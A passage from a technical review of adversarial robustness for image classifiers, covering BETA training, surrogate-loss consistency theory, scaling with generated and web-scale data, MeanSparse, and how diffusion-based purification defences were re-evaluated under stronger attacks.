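
BETA's clearest advantage is at the last checkpoint, because its robust accuracy declines much less. At the best checkpoint, models trained with ten-step BETA and ten-step PGD were about equally robust under APGD, though BETA's clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher. Anyone who already uses early stopping therefore gains little robustness from BETA, which needs several times as many attack steps.

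BETA can also test trained networks. Robey and colleagues ran it for 30 steps on nine leading RobustBench models. Its estimates of robust accuracy were at most 0.17 points above AutoAttack's, and it was about five times faster on average. But targeted APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, gave an equal or lower estimate than BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps. Targeted APGD also attacks wrong classes one at a time with a margin-based loss, so the idea behind BETA's attacker was already in use for testing. The newer step was to train with it.

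### Does the wrong loss cause robust overfitting?

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of the surrogate loss, and that a correct formulation is enough to remove it. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024, posted online in September 2025), repeats the argument with the same two tables of results. The experiments show that BETA training largely avoids the decline in this setting, but not that cross-entropy caused it.

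BETA's attacker is also stronger, which could reduce overfitting regardless of its loss. Running nine targeted attacks per image with cross-entropy would help separate the effect of the attacker's strength from that of its loss.

The timing of the decline also shows that a faulty loss can't be the whole cause. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the decline began only after a learning-rate cut, but the attacker used the same loss before and after the cut.

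It could still contribute if, after the cut, the network learned to make errors that a cross-entropy attack misses. BETA should then find many more errors than PGD at the last checkpoint, but it found slightly fewer. For the PGD-trained network, accuracy at that checkpoint was 40.21% under ten-step BETA and 39.90% under ten-step PGD. At the best checkpoint, accuracy was three points lower under BETA (43.64% against 46.74%).

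The size of the decline also depends on the attack used to measure it. For the PGD-trained network, it was 6.8 points under ten-step PGD, 3.4 under BETA and 1.7 under APGD. At the last checkpoint, APGD found fewer errors than plain PGD, which is odd because APGD was designed to improve on PGD. The decline is probably real, since all the attacks show it, but its size is uncertain.

Mianjy and Arora ran a cleaner test of the loss. They kept a single attack per image and changed only what it maximised. Their attack maximised a "reflected" loss, −ln(1 + e^z), where z is the margin, instead of the two-class cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−z)). The reflected loss is a lower bound on the error, whereas cross-entropy is an upper bound. With more than two classes, the attack targeted the highest-scoring wrong class.

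PreActResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and with the reflected loss never differed by more than 0.6 points in robust accuracy across 16 combinations of attack radius and number of steps. At a radius of 8/255 with 16 steps, robust accuracy was 48.9% with cross-entropy and 48.8% with the reflected loss. The runs lasted only 20 epochs, which is too short to show much about overfitting late in training, and aiming at one class is weaker than BETA's search over all classes. Still, the results suggest that the attacker's loss matters less in practice than the ten-class example implies.

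The choice of loss can matter more through its effect on the size of the gradient. When an image has a margin of 5, cross-entropy has a slope of only 0.007, while the reflected loss has a slope of 0.993, so an attack whose step size depends on the gradient hardly moves with cross-entropy. Mianjy and Arora tested this on networks that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. On an ordinarily trained network, an ℓ2 PGD attack produced a robust error of 0.3% with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss. Reflection made no difference to FGSM, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, because with two classes both losses give the same signs. The PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues also uses signs, so it avoids most of this problem until the gradient rounds to zero.

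### When does a low surrogate loss mean few errors?

Even with a corrected attacker, the defender's loss may still be the wrong one to minimise. The upper bound it places on errors is useful when the loss can get close to zero. If some errors are unavoidable, the defender needs to know that minimising the adversarial loss also minimises the adversarial error. A loss guarantees this if it is adversarially consistent, meaning that, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose adversarial loss approaches its minimum also has an adversarial error that approaches its minimum.

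Most of this theory covers two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier computes a score f(x) and predicts its sign, and the loss φ(α) depends on α = y · f(x), which is positive for a correct prediction. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that a continuous, non-increasing loss that falls to zero for large α is adversarially consistent exactly when

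inf over α of [ ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ] < φ(0)

The left side is the lowest average loss at a point where both labels are equally likely. The condition requires that some nonzero score gives a lower average loss there than a score of zero. Every convex loss fails it, because the average of a convex function at α and −α is never below its value at 0. Two-class cross-entropy and most other standard classification losses are convex, so they fail the condition, even though many convex losses are consistent for ordinary classification.

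A score near zero is dangerous because a tiny change can reverse its sign. Frank and Niles-Weed show this with an extreme case adapted from Meunier and colleagues. Both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball, and the attacker can move any point to any other point in it. Labelling everything −1 gives an adversarial error of 50%, the lowest possible. A classifier that scores 0.01 at the centre and −0.01 everywhere else has an adversarial error of 100%, because the attacker can move every +1 example off the centre and every −1 example onto it. But its worst-case cross-entropy is 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. Moving the two scores closer to zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

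The ρ-margin loss avoids this failure. It is

φ(α) = min(1, max(1 − α/ρ, 0))

so it equals 1 for any wrong prediction, falls in a straight line as α rises from 0 to ρ, and is zero beyond that. With ρ = 1, the average of φ(1) and φ(−1) is 0.5, well below φ(0) = 1, so the condition holds. In the example above, the bad classifier has a loss of 1, twice the minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed also proved that the gap between a classifier's adversarial error and the best possible error is no larger than the corresponding gap in ρ-margin loss. If the loss is within 0.02 of its minimum, the error is within two percentage points of its own. The price is that the loss is flat for wrong predictions, so those images provide no gradient for training.

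The failure of convex losses may be rare, since the known counterexample is artificial. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows which distributions cause it when the data have a probability density. A convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is then also adversarially consistent for a given distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest adversarial error is unique. Two classifiers count as the same if they differ only in regions where the choice of label doesn't affect that error.

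Two bell curves of equal width illustrate the condition. If their centres are 4 units apart, the best robust classifier is unique for any radius below 2, and convex losses work. At a radius of 2 or more, the attacker can push each class at least to the midpoint, so labelling everything +1 is as good as labelling everything −1, and consistency fails. Convex losses also work when the classes are more than two radii apart, because a classifier with no adversarial errors then exists. But Frank cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive radius, and there is no general test for high-dimensional data such as images.

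### Later results on rates and rankings

Consistency describes what happens as the loss approaches its minimum, but training always stops short of that minimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives what appear to be the first bounds on how quickly adversarial error falls with the losses most common in adversarial training, including convex ones. When zero adversarial error is possible, the error is at most the adversarial loss divided by φ(0).

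When some errors are unavoidable, the bound depends on how ambiguous the labels are after the best possible attack. Suppose 75% of labels are +1 in one region and 75% are −1 in another, and the regions are at least twice the attack radius apart. For two-class cross-entropy, the excess error is then at most about 20 times the excess loss, so a loss within about 0.0005 of its minimum guarantees an error within one percentage point of the best possible. The factor grows without limit as the labels approach an even split. Frank notes that the constants may not be the best possible.

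The loss can also rank classifiers in a different order from their robust error. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) let an attacker divide a perturbation budget among images, with the usual limit per image as a special case. They found that the only losses that always preserve the order are rescaled versions of the error count, with an optional constant for each label. Any loss that gives confident and hesitant correct predictions different values can therefore misrank classifiers.

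A network can have a lower average cross-entropy under attack than another network and still be less robust. Suppose a two-class network keeps a margin of 0.01 on every image under the worst attack. It is fully robust, and its average cross-entropy is 0.688. A second network has a margin of −0.01 on 95% of images and 5 on the rest. Its robust accuracy is only 5%, but its average loss is lower, at 0.664. Le and colleagues proved that such reversals can be almost as large as possible. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy had the higher estimated robust error.

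Margin losses have the same defect, so replacing the defender's cross-entropy with one wouldn't solve the ranking problem. This doesn't contradict the argument for BETA, whose attacker uses the margin to search for errors in one fixed network, not to choose between networks. The requirement is very strict, since the order has to agree for every dataset and every pair of classifiers, so a loss can fail it and still be a good guide in most cases.

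The consistency results above all let the classifier be any function, but a real network can represent only some functions. An H-consistency bound accounts for this by limiting how far a classifier's error is from the best in a chosen family H, given how far its loss is from the best in that family. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, shows that under mild assumptions no useful bound of this kind exists for the worst-case version of a convex loss. The ordinary sigmoid loss fails as well. Bounds do exist for the ρ-margin loss, so the main conclusion of Frank and Niles-Weed still holds when the classifier is restricted to realistic families.

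Zhong also derives bounds for smooth adversarial versions of a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. In every setting tested, networks trained with these losses had higher clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack than networks trained with TRADES. This suggests that the theory can lead to better training methods, though beating one other method doesn't show that consistency caused the improvement.

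### Can training reach the minimum?

A good loss is of little use if training can't minimise it. Mianjy and Arora proved that adversarial training with their reflected attack does succeed in a simple case. Their assumptions are restrictive:

- The network has two layers and separates two classes. Its activation function is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant between 0 and 1. Training changes only the first layer.
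- A flat boundary separates the classes, with every example at least a distance γ from it.
- The attacker's ℓ2 radius ν is smaller than γ.
- Inputs have bounded length, and both the attack and the training use suitably small steps.

Under these conditions, training finds a network with an expected robust error of at most 2e, for any chosen e above zero, in a number of steps proportional to 1/((γ − ν)²e²). Halving the target error takes about four times as many steps. The number of steps also grows as the radius ν approaches the margin γ. With γ = 1, raising the radius from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the factor 1/(γ − ν)² by 25.

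Unlike earlier guarantees, this one holds for a network of any width and any bounded starting weights. It also covers the attack itself, whereas previous proofs assumed that the attacker finds the best perturbation. The reflected loss matters for this part of the proof because it is concave in the margin, which helps show that gradient steps make progress.

The guarantee counts an error only if the attacker can make the network wrong by more than a small threshold, because PGD may need an unlimited number of steps to find a perturbation that only just changes the label. The threshold can be arbitrarily small, but it reaches zero only if the network is linear. A linear classifier could also solve the same problem, since a flat boundary separates the data. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge this and present the result as a first step for a case where they knew of no earlier guarantee.

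## How much do architecture, data and scale improve robustness?

In the comparisons above, changing the loss or attack objective usually changed robust accuracy by only a few points. Architecture, training data and compute can matter more. With the same TRADES loss on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from about 54% to 74%, depending on network size, the number of training images and training time.

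### Changing one ingredient at a time on ImageNet

Singh and colleagues worked mainly with two kinds of network. A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and repeatedly lets each patch draw information from all the others. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image so that each layer combines neighbouring values. They trained both at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 with two attack steps and ran AutoAttack on 5,000 test images. They also tested two threat models that the networks had not met in training: an ℓ2 radius of 2 and an ℓ1 radius of 75. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the individual changes.)

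They changed the architecture by replacing the stem, the first part of the network, with a convolutional one. The usual stem cuts the image into separate squares and converts each one in a single operation, while a convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually with overlapping filters. In ConvNeXt, the new stem has two layers of 3-by-3 filters that each halve the width and height, so an image 224 pixels wide becomes a grid 112 and then 56 units wide, the same final size that the usual 4-by-4 squares produce. The new stem adds only about 2% to the compute per image.

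The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-T, a small version with 28.6 million weights, as Singh and colleagues added training ingredients one by one. Each cell gives the result with the usual stem, then with the convolutional stem.

| Training recipe | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 (unseen) | ℓ1, 75 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 64.0% / 64.2% | 37.1% / 37.6% | 28.9% / 40.2% | 8.8% / 18.6% |
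| + clean pre-training | 69.4% / 69.1% | 41.6% / 42.2% | 42.4% / 42.4% | 18.9% / 19.7% |
| + heavy augmentation | 71.0% / 69.1% | 46.5% / 47.5% | 38.1% / 47.8% | 14.9% / 24.6% |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.4% / 72.7% | 48.6% / 49.5% | 38.0% / 48.4% | 14.9% / 24.5% |

Clean pre-training means starting from a network that can already classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. Heavy augmentation distorts the training images, for example by recolouring them, blending two images and their labels, pasting part of one image into another, or blanking out a region. These distortions are standard in ordinary training but had often made adversarial training collapse, and a ConvNeXt with random starting weights failed to train with them here too. A network with random weights has to learn what objects look like from distorted images while an attacker alters every one of them. A pre-trained network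 already recognises the objects and starts with a low loss on clean images, so the first stages of adversarial training are much easier.

With the convolutional stem, heavy augmentation gave the largest gain in ℓ∞ robustness, 5.3 points, without extra epochs. Clean pre-training gave 4.6 points using only the standard ImageNet images, and starting from networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21K brought no further benefit. But the networks with the convolutional stem first needed 100 epochs of ordinary training, which takes about as much compute as 33 epochs of two-step adversarial training, and most of their weights came from already trained networks. Extending adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs took six times the compute and added only 2.0 points.

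For a small ViT with a convolutional stem, heavy augmentation slightly lowered robust accuracy at 50 epochs, from 44.3% to 44.0%. Extending training to 300 epochs then raised it to 48.1%. Singh and colleagues conclude that such networks need longer training to benefit from augmentation.

The convolutional stem added at most one point of ℓ∞ robustness to ConvNeXt-T. It helped more against the unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, adding about ten points under each norm in the final network. After clean pre-training alone, the two stems were equally robust in ℓ2 and nearly so in ℓ1, and the gap reappeared only with heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps.

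Using a stronger attack during training mattered less than the training recipe. At 50 epochs, using one attack step instead of two lowered robust accuracy from 47.5% to 46.4%. At 300 epochs, adding a third step raised it from 49.5% to 50.2% but used about a third more compute.

Returns diminished for larger networks too. A ConvNeXt with 88.8 million weights had a robust accuracy of 54.4% after 50 epochs and 56.1% after 250. A third attack step raised it to 56.3%, the best result at the training resolution. A ViT of similar size was less robust to ℓ∞ attacks (54.7%) but more robust to the unseen ℓ2 attack (56.3%, compared with 49.1% for the ConvNeXt), so the better architecture depends on the threat model.

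Testing the two-step ConvNeXt on images 256 pixels wide instead of 224 raised its robust accuracy further, to 57.3%. This is surprising because a larger image gives an ℓ∞ attacker about 30% more values to change, which would strengthen the attack on a linear model. At 4/255, the network's better recognition of larger images evidently outweighed this effect. At 8/255, the trade-off was less favourable, and images 288 pixels wide or more lowered robust accuracy.

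### Training on generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a large network can memorise them even when an attacker alters them. Adding photographs from other datasets helps, but suitable ones aren't always available. Diffusion models can generate additional images. They learn to remove noise from images, then create new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps.

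In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They specified the class of each image they generated, so every image came with a label. For their set of one million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. Each training batch then mixed real and generated images in a fixed ratio. Each epoch still used 50,000 images, so training the classifier took the same amount of compute however many images they generated, though generating them took extra compute.

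The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for WideResNet-28-10 after 400 epochs.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The network lost nine points to robust overfitting without generated images, but essentially nothing with 500,000 or more. As the number of images grew, accuracy fell on the training set and rose on the test set, as expected if the network could no longer memorise individual images. This fits the explanation that robust overfitting is memorisation after a learning-rate cut, although more data would also help under most other explanations.

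Going from one million to 50 million generated images raised robust accuracy by only about one point. Wang, Pang and colleagues think that the network was too small to use them all. Training was also too short, since 400 epochs can use at most 16 million generated images. Longer training helped when there was enough data. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, robust accuracy rose from 63.7% after 400 epochs to 65.7% after 800, 67.1% after 1,600 and 67.3% after 2,400. With no generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%.

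Higher-quality generated images improve robustness up to a point. Quality is usually measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. With one million generated images, those made in five steps had an FID of 35.5 and gave a robust accuracy of 57.8%, which was still better than using no generated images. Ten steps lowered the FID to 2.5 and raised robust accuracy to 62.8%, and twenty steps gave an FID of 1.8 and a robust accuracy of 63.4%.

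The largest network, WideResNet-70-16, reached 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy after training on 50 million images for 2,000 epochs. The previous best robust accuracy without outside data was 66.11%, from the same architecture trained for just as long on 100 million images from an older diffusion model. On CIFAR-100 the gain was larger, from 34.64% to 42.67%. Unlike on ImageNet, heavier augmentation did not help, perhaps because the generated images were already varied enough.

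*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes a method that uses a diffusion model's images and also trains the classifier to align its internal representations with those of the diffusion model. This alignment consistently improved adversarial training across the datasets tested.

### Training on a billion images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues scaled adversarial training much further on ImageNet, using real images. Their method, AdvXL, reduces the compute needed by splitting training into two stages. The long first stage uses small images, 112 pixels wide, and a one-step attack. The short second stage uses full-size images and a three-step attack. For a medium-sized ViT, shrinking the images in the first stage cut total compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points. The second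 stage raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%.

Images from the web have captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore uses the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to turn each caption into a list of numbers. The classifier learns to turn an attacked image into numbers that are closer to its own caption's than to those of other captions. At test time, class names replace the captions.

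The table shows how robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD changed with network size, data and training length. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are increasingly large networks. Compute is relative to the first row.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Compute | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
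| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million images) | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L, longer training | ImageNet-21K | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H, longer training | ImageNet-21K | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L, longer training | LAION-400M (400 million) | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H, longer training | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute but added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. More varied data improved ViT-L by 1.4 points without extra training compute and made the larger network worthwhile. From the first row to the last, robust accuracy rose by roughly 2.5 points for each doubling of compute, with no sign of slowing at the end. Each further point still takes more compute than the one before, because each doubling adds twice as much compute as the last.

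The largest network, with a billion weights, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The best earlier network reached 59.6% under AutoAttack with about a twelfth of the compute. Robustness to the unseen attacks also rose, to 70.4% in ℓ2 and 46.7% in ℓ1. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that the same training without their shortcuts would have needed about 20 times as much compute. Most earlier networks were trained only on ImageNet, so the comparison shows what much more data and compute can achieve together. The controlled rows of the table are better evidence for the effect of each.

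Scale can also change which architecture is more robust. A medium-sized ConvNeXt was more robust than ViT-B with ImageNet alone (54.2% vs. 52.5%), but with LAION-400M, ViT-L was more robust than a large ConvNeXt (62.2% vs. 58.5%).

### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict the returns on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the test loss under attack. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

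L = 0.48 + 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The second term is the loss from having too small a network, and the third is the loss from having too few images. The first remains however large N and D become. A second fitted formula converts the loss to accuracy under a forty-step PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

With 100 million weights and 100 million images, L is about 0.70 and the predicted robust accuracy is 73%. Halving the second term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the third takes about 20 times as many images. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so halving both terms takes about 370 times as much compute and raises predicted accuracy to 81%. That is about one point per doubling of compute, less than half the rate in the AdvXL experiments. The settings differ too much to isolate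 a cause, but the contrast suggests that ImageNet had more room for improvement.

The study's formulas implied that earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network with 79 million weights confirmed this. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the 267-million-weight network of Wang, Pang and colleagues, which used the same compute. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million image samples, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

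As N and D grow without limit, the predicted accuracy levels off at about 90% if the generated images are perfect, and at about 84% if they match the quality of one of the best generators in the study. Matching the human volunteers described below, who also reach about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about 700 million times the compute of the best network. The exact figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated across nearly nine powers of ten from one family of architectures and one training method. Still, the estimate makes it very unlikely that scaling this method alone will solve CIFAR-10.

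### Some attacked images mislead people too

The predicted ceiling might reflect a weakness of the networks, or some attacked images might no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified to three members of their team and to GPT-4. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly.

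They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the participants made the same wrong choice, because the attack had made the image look like another class. In others, no object was clearly visible. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

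This undermines the assumption that a radius of 8/255 always preserves the true label, but it does not establish that 90% is the limit. Three researchers are a very small sample, and their accuracy was well short of perfect even before the attack. The human figure also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks misled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images could grow as networks improve. The close match between the human figure and the predicted ceiling may therefore be partly a coincidence.

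### The best current results

The four highest AutoAttack scores that Bunzel lists all come from MeanSparse, a small addition to an adversarially trained network. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) records the mean and standard deviation of each channel (the output of one filter) over the training set, then replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself. If a channel has a mean of 0.50 and the threshold is 0.05, every value from 0.45 to 0.55 becomes 0.50, and values outside that range stay unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

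The method needs no retraining. Collecting the statistics took less than two minutes on CIFAR-10 and about an hour and a half on ImageNet. The method raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28% and barely changed clean accuracy. The best CIFAR-100 network gained 2.1 points, reaching 44.78%, and the ImageNet network gained 2.6, reaching 62.12%.

However, replacing a range of values with a constant also removes the gradient there, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that robustness also improved against attacks that use no gradients, and that an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced the gain only slightly. The RobustBench leaderboard includes results from a stronger attack, APGD with BPDA, a technique that substitutes a smooth function for the flat one when computing gradients. This attack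 lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse, and on CIFAR-100 to 42.25%, below the original network's 42.66%. Croce and colleagues accept such outside evaluations to keep defences from becoming too well adapted to AutoAttack.

In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10 and the 2023 network of Wang, Pang and colleagues first on CIFAR-100. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, lists the same two networks first. The table uses the lowest known robust accuracy for each network.

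| Benchmark | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse, 2024 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, leaderboard | Swin-L with MeanSparse, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, web-scale data | AdvXL ViT-g, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

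The ℓ2 figure and the ImageNet leaderboard figure are AutoAttack scores for MeanSparse, so a BPDA attack might lower them too. Without MeanSparse, the same networks score 84.97% and 59.56%, respectively. The leaderboard entries that Bunzel collected do not include AdvXL, and 29 of the 30 for ImageNet used no additional training data.

A newer result is higher but comes from a different test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 for a randomised network that had no adversarial training. The test was a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which averages gradients over 20 random draws. RobustBench excludes randomised networks, so these figures can't be ranked against those in the table. The paper compares its CIFAR-10 result with 71.29%, the best earlier figure for a randomised defence under the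 same protocol.

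## Can purifying inputs or assuming a weaker attacker give better results?

Adversarial training changes the classifier and assumes an attacker who knows everything about it. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each image before classification. PubDef, a defence from 2023, still trains on attacked images but assumes an attacker who has never seen the defended network. Purification and PubDef have both produced higher robust accuracies than adversarial training, but purification's figures fell sharply under better attacks, and PubDef's apply only to the weaker attacker.

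### How diffusion-based purification works

A purifier is a generative model that moves an input towards the ordinary images it learned from. In principle it can remove many kinds of perturbation and works with any existing classifier. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a diffusion model, the same kind of generator that supplies extra images for adversarial training. It has three steps:

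1. Add random noise to the input, enough to drown out a small perturbation.
2. Remove the noise gradually with the diffusion model, typically in about 100 steps.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

The noisy image is √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where x is the input, z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between x and z. If α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, a perturbation of radius 8/255 is 0.063 on this scale and shrinks to 0.060 in the noisy image. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large.

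The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation but not so strong that it erases the object. In *ADBM* (2024), adding more noise steadily raised DiffPure's robust accuracy and lowered its clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 90.07% clean accuracy and 71.29% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The robust accuracy was several points higher than that of the best adversarially trained networks of the time.

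### Searching for a cleaner image

Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, replaced the long denoising sequence with a direct search. Their method, ScoreOpt, starts from the received image x_a and takes gradient steps that change a working copy x to lower

‖D(x + σz₁) − x‖² + ‖D(x + σz₁) − D(x_a + σz₂)‖²

Here D is the diffusion model's denoiser, σ is a randomly chosen noise level, and z₁ and z₂ are random noise. The first term is small when the denoiser can recover x from a noisy version of it, which is easier for ordinary images. The second term keeps the result close to the received image. Without it, a long search gradually loses the image's content, and both clean and robust accuracy fall. About five search steps are enough, though each takes about twice as long as a denoising step.

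ScoreOpt's robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 93.44% clean and 90.59% robust accuracy under an attack combining BPDA, which computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random runs. When Zhang and colleagues instead used PGD with EOT and a closer approximation of the purifier's gradient, robust accuracy was 67.68%, with 95.02% clean accuracy.

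Attacks using this closer approximation succeeded at almost the same rate as attacks using exact gradients. But the comparison used a version of ScoreOpt with only one search step, so it provides little evidence about errors that build up over several steps.

### Training the purifier itself

A purifier trained only to produce realistic images may produce a realistic image of the wrong class. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, therefore trained the purifier to help the classifier. Their best version adds noise to an image, blanks out random patches covering a quarter of it, and uses a generator to fill in the picture. The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. During training, they attack the images with FGSM, include the classifier's error on the restored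 images in the generator's loss, and update only the generator's weights.

For WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, this training raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 59.57% to 72.85%, with 90.62% clean accuracy. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, AToP reached 91.99% clean and 76.37% robust accuracy. Under StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values, AToP with a ResNet-50 classifier kept 56.4% accuracy, compared with 4.8% for ℓ∞ adversarial training.

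Some of the other results suggest that the attacks were not finding the worst perturbations. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, AToP's accuracy was 75.20% under FGSM but 82.03% under PGD with 1,000 steps. PGD can reach every perturbation that FGSM can, so it should lower accuracy at least as much if its gradients are useful. These tests used BPDA, while the headline CIFAR-10 results used AutoAttack with EOT and may not have the same problem. The main re-evaluations of purification cover diffusion models but not AToP, so its true robustness is uncertain.

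### Why random, many-step defences are hard to test

An attacker needs to know how a small change to the input affects the final prediction. With DiffPure, this means computing a gradient through about 100 runs of a large network, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. BPDA avoids the problem by ignoring the purifier when computing the gradient. This works fairly well against blurring or JPEG compression, which barely change most images. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so BPDA's gradient can be badly wrong.

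Attackers can save memory by storing only some intermediate images and recomputing the rest. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found mistakes in every earlier implementation of this method they examined. In some, rounding could make the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the purifier. An attack with such a mistake still runs but finds fewer errors, so the defence looks stronger than it is.

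Randomness causes a separate difficulty for the attacker, who has to choose a perturbation before knowing which noise the purifier will draw. EOT handles this by averaging gradients over several draws. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) argued that this average can be useless. If half the draws are vulnerable to one perturbation and half to its opposite, the gradients cancel out.

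The usual scoring method also understates the risk. Earlier studies purified the final attacked image once and recorded whether the prediction was right. Suppose an image has a 10% chance of being misclassified on each run. It will usually be classified correctly in this test, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, which may be enough to get past a login system.

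### How far the reported robustness fell

DiffHammer tries to keep gradients from cancelling each other out by focusing on random purifications that share a weakness. At each step, it samples ten purifications, estimates which ones the same perturbation could defeat, and gives their gradients more weight. Differentiating through purification takes a lot of computation, so DiffHammer does this for only one representative sample.

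Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradient calculation and used ordinary AutoAttack with EOT. On a single run, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study. The table shows other results for DiffPure with WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | How the defence is scored | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, original study | One run | 71.29% |
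| PGD with EOT, listed by Zhang and colleagues | One run | 57.03% |
| DiffHammer | Average of ten runs | 42.54% |
| DiffHammer | All ten runs must be correct | 22.66% |
| AutoAttack with corrected gradients | All ten runs must be correct | 17.19% |
| AutoAttack with corrected gradients | Majority vote of ten runs | 39.45% |

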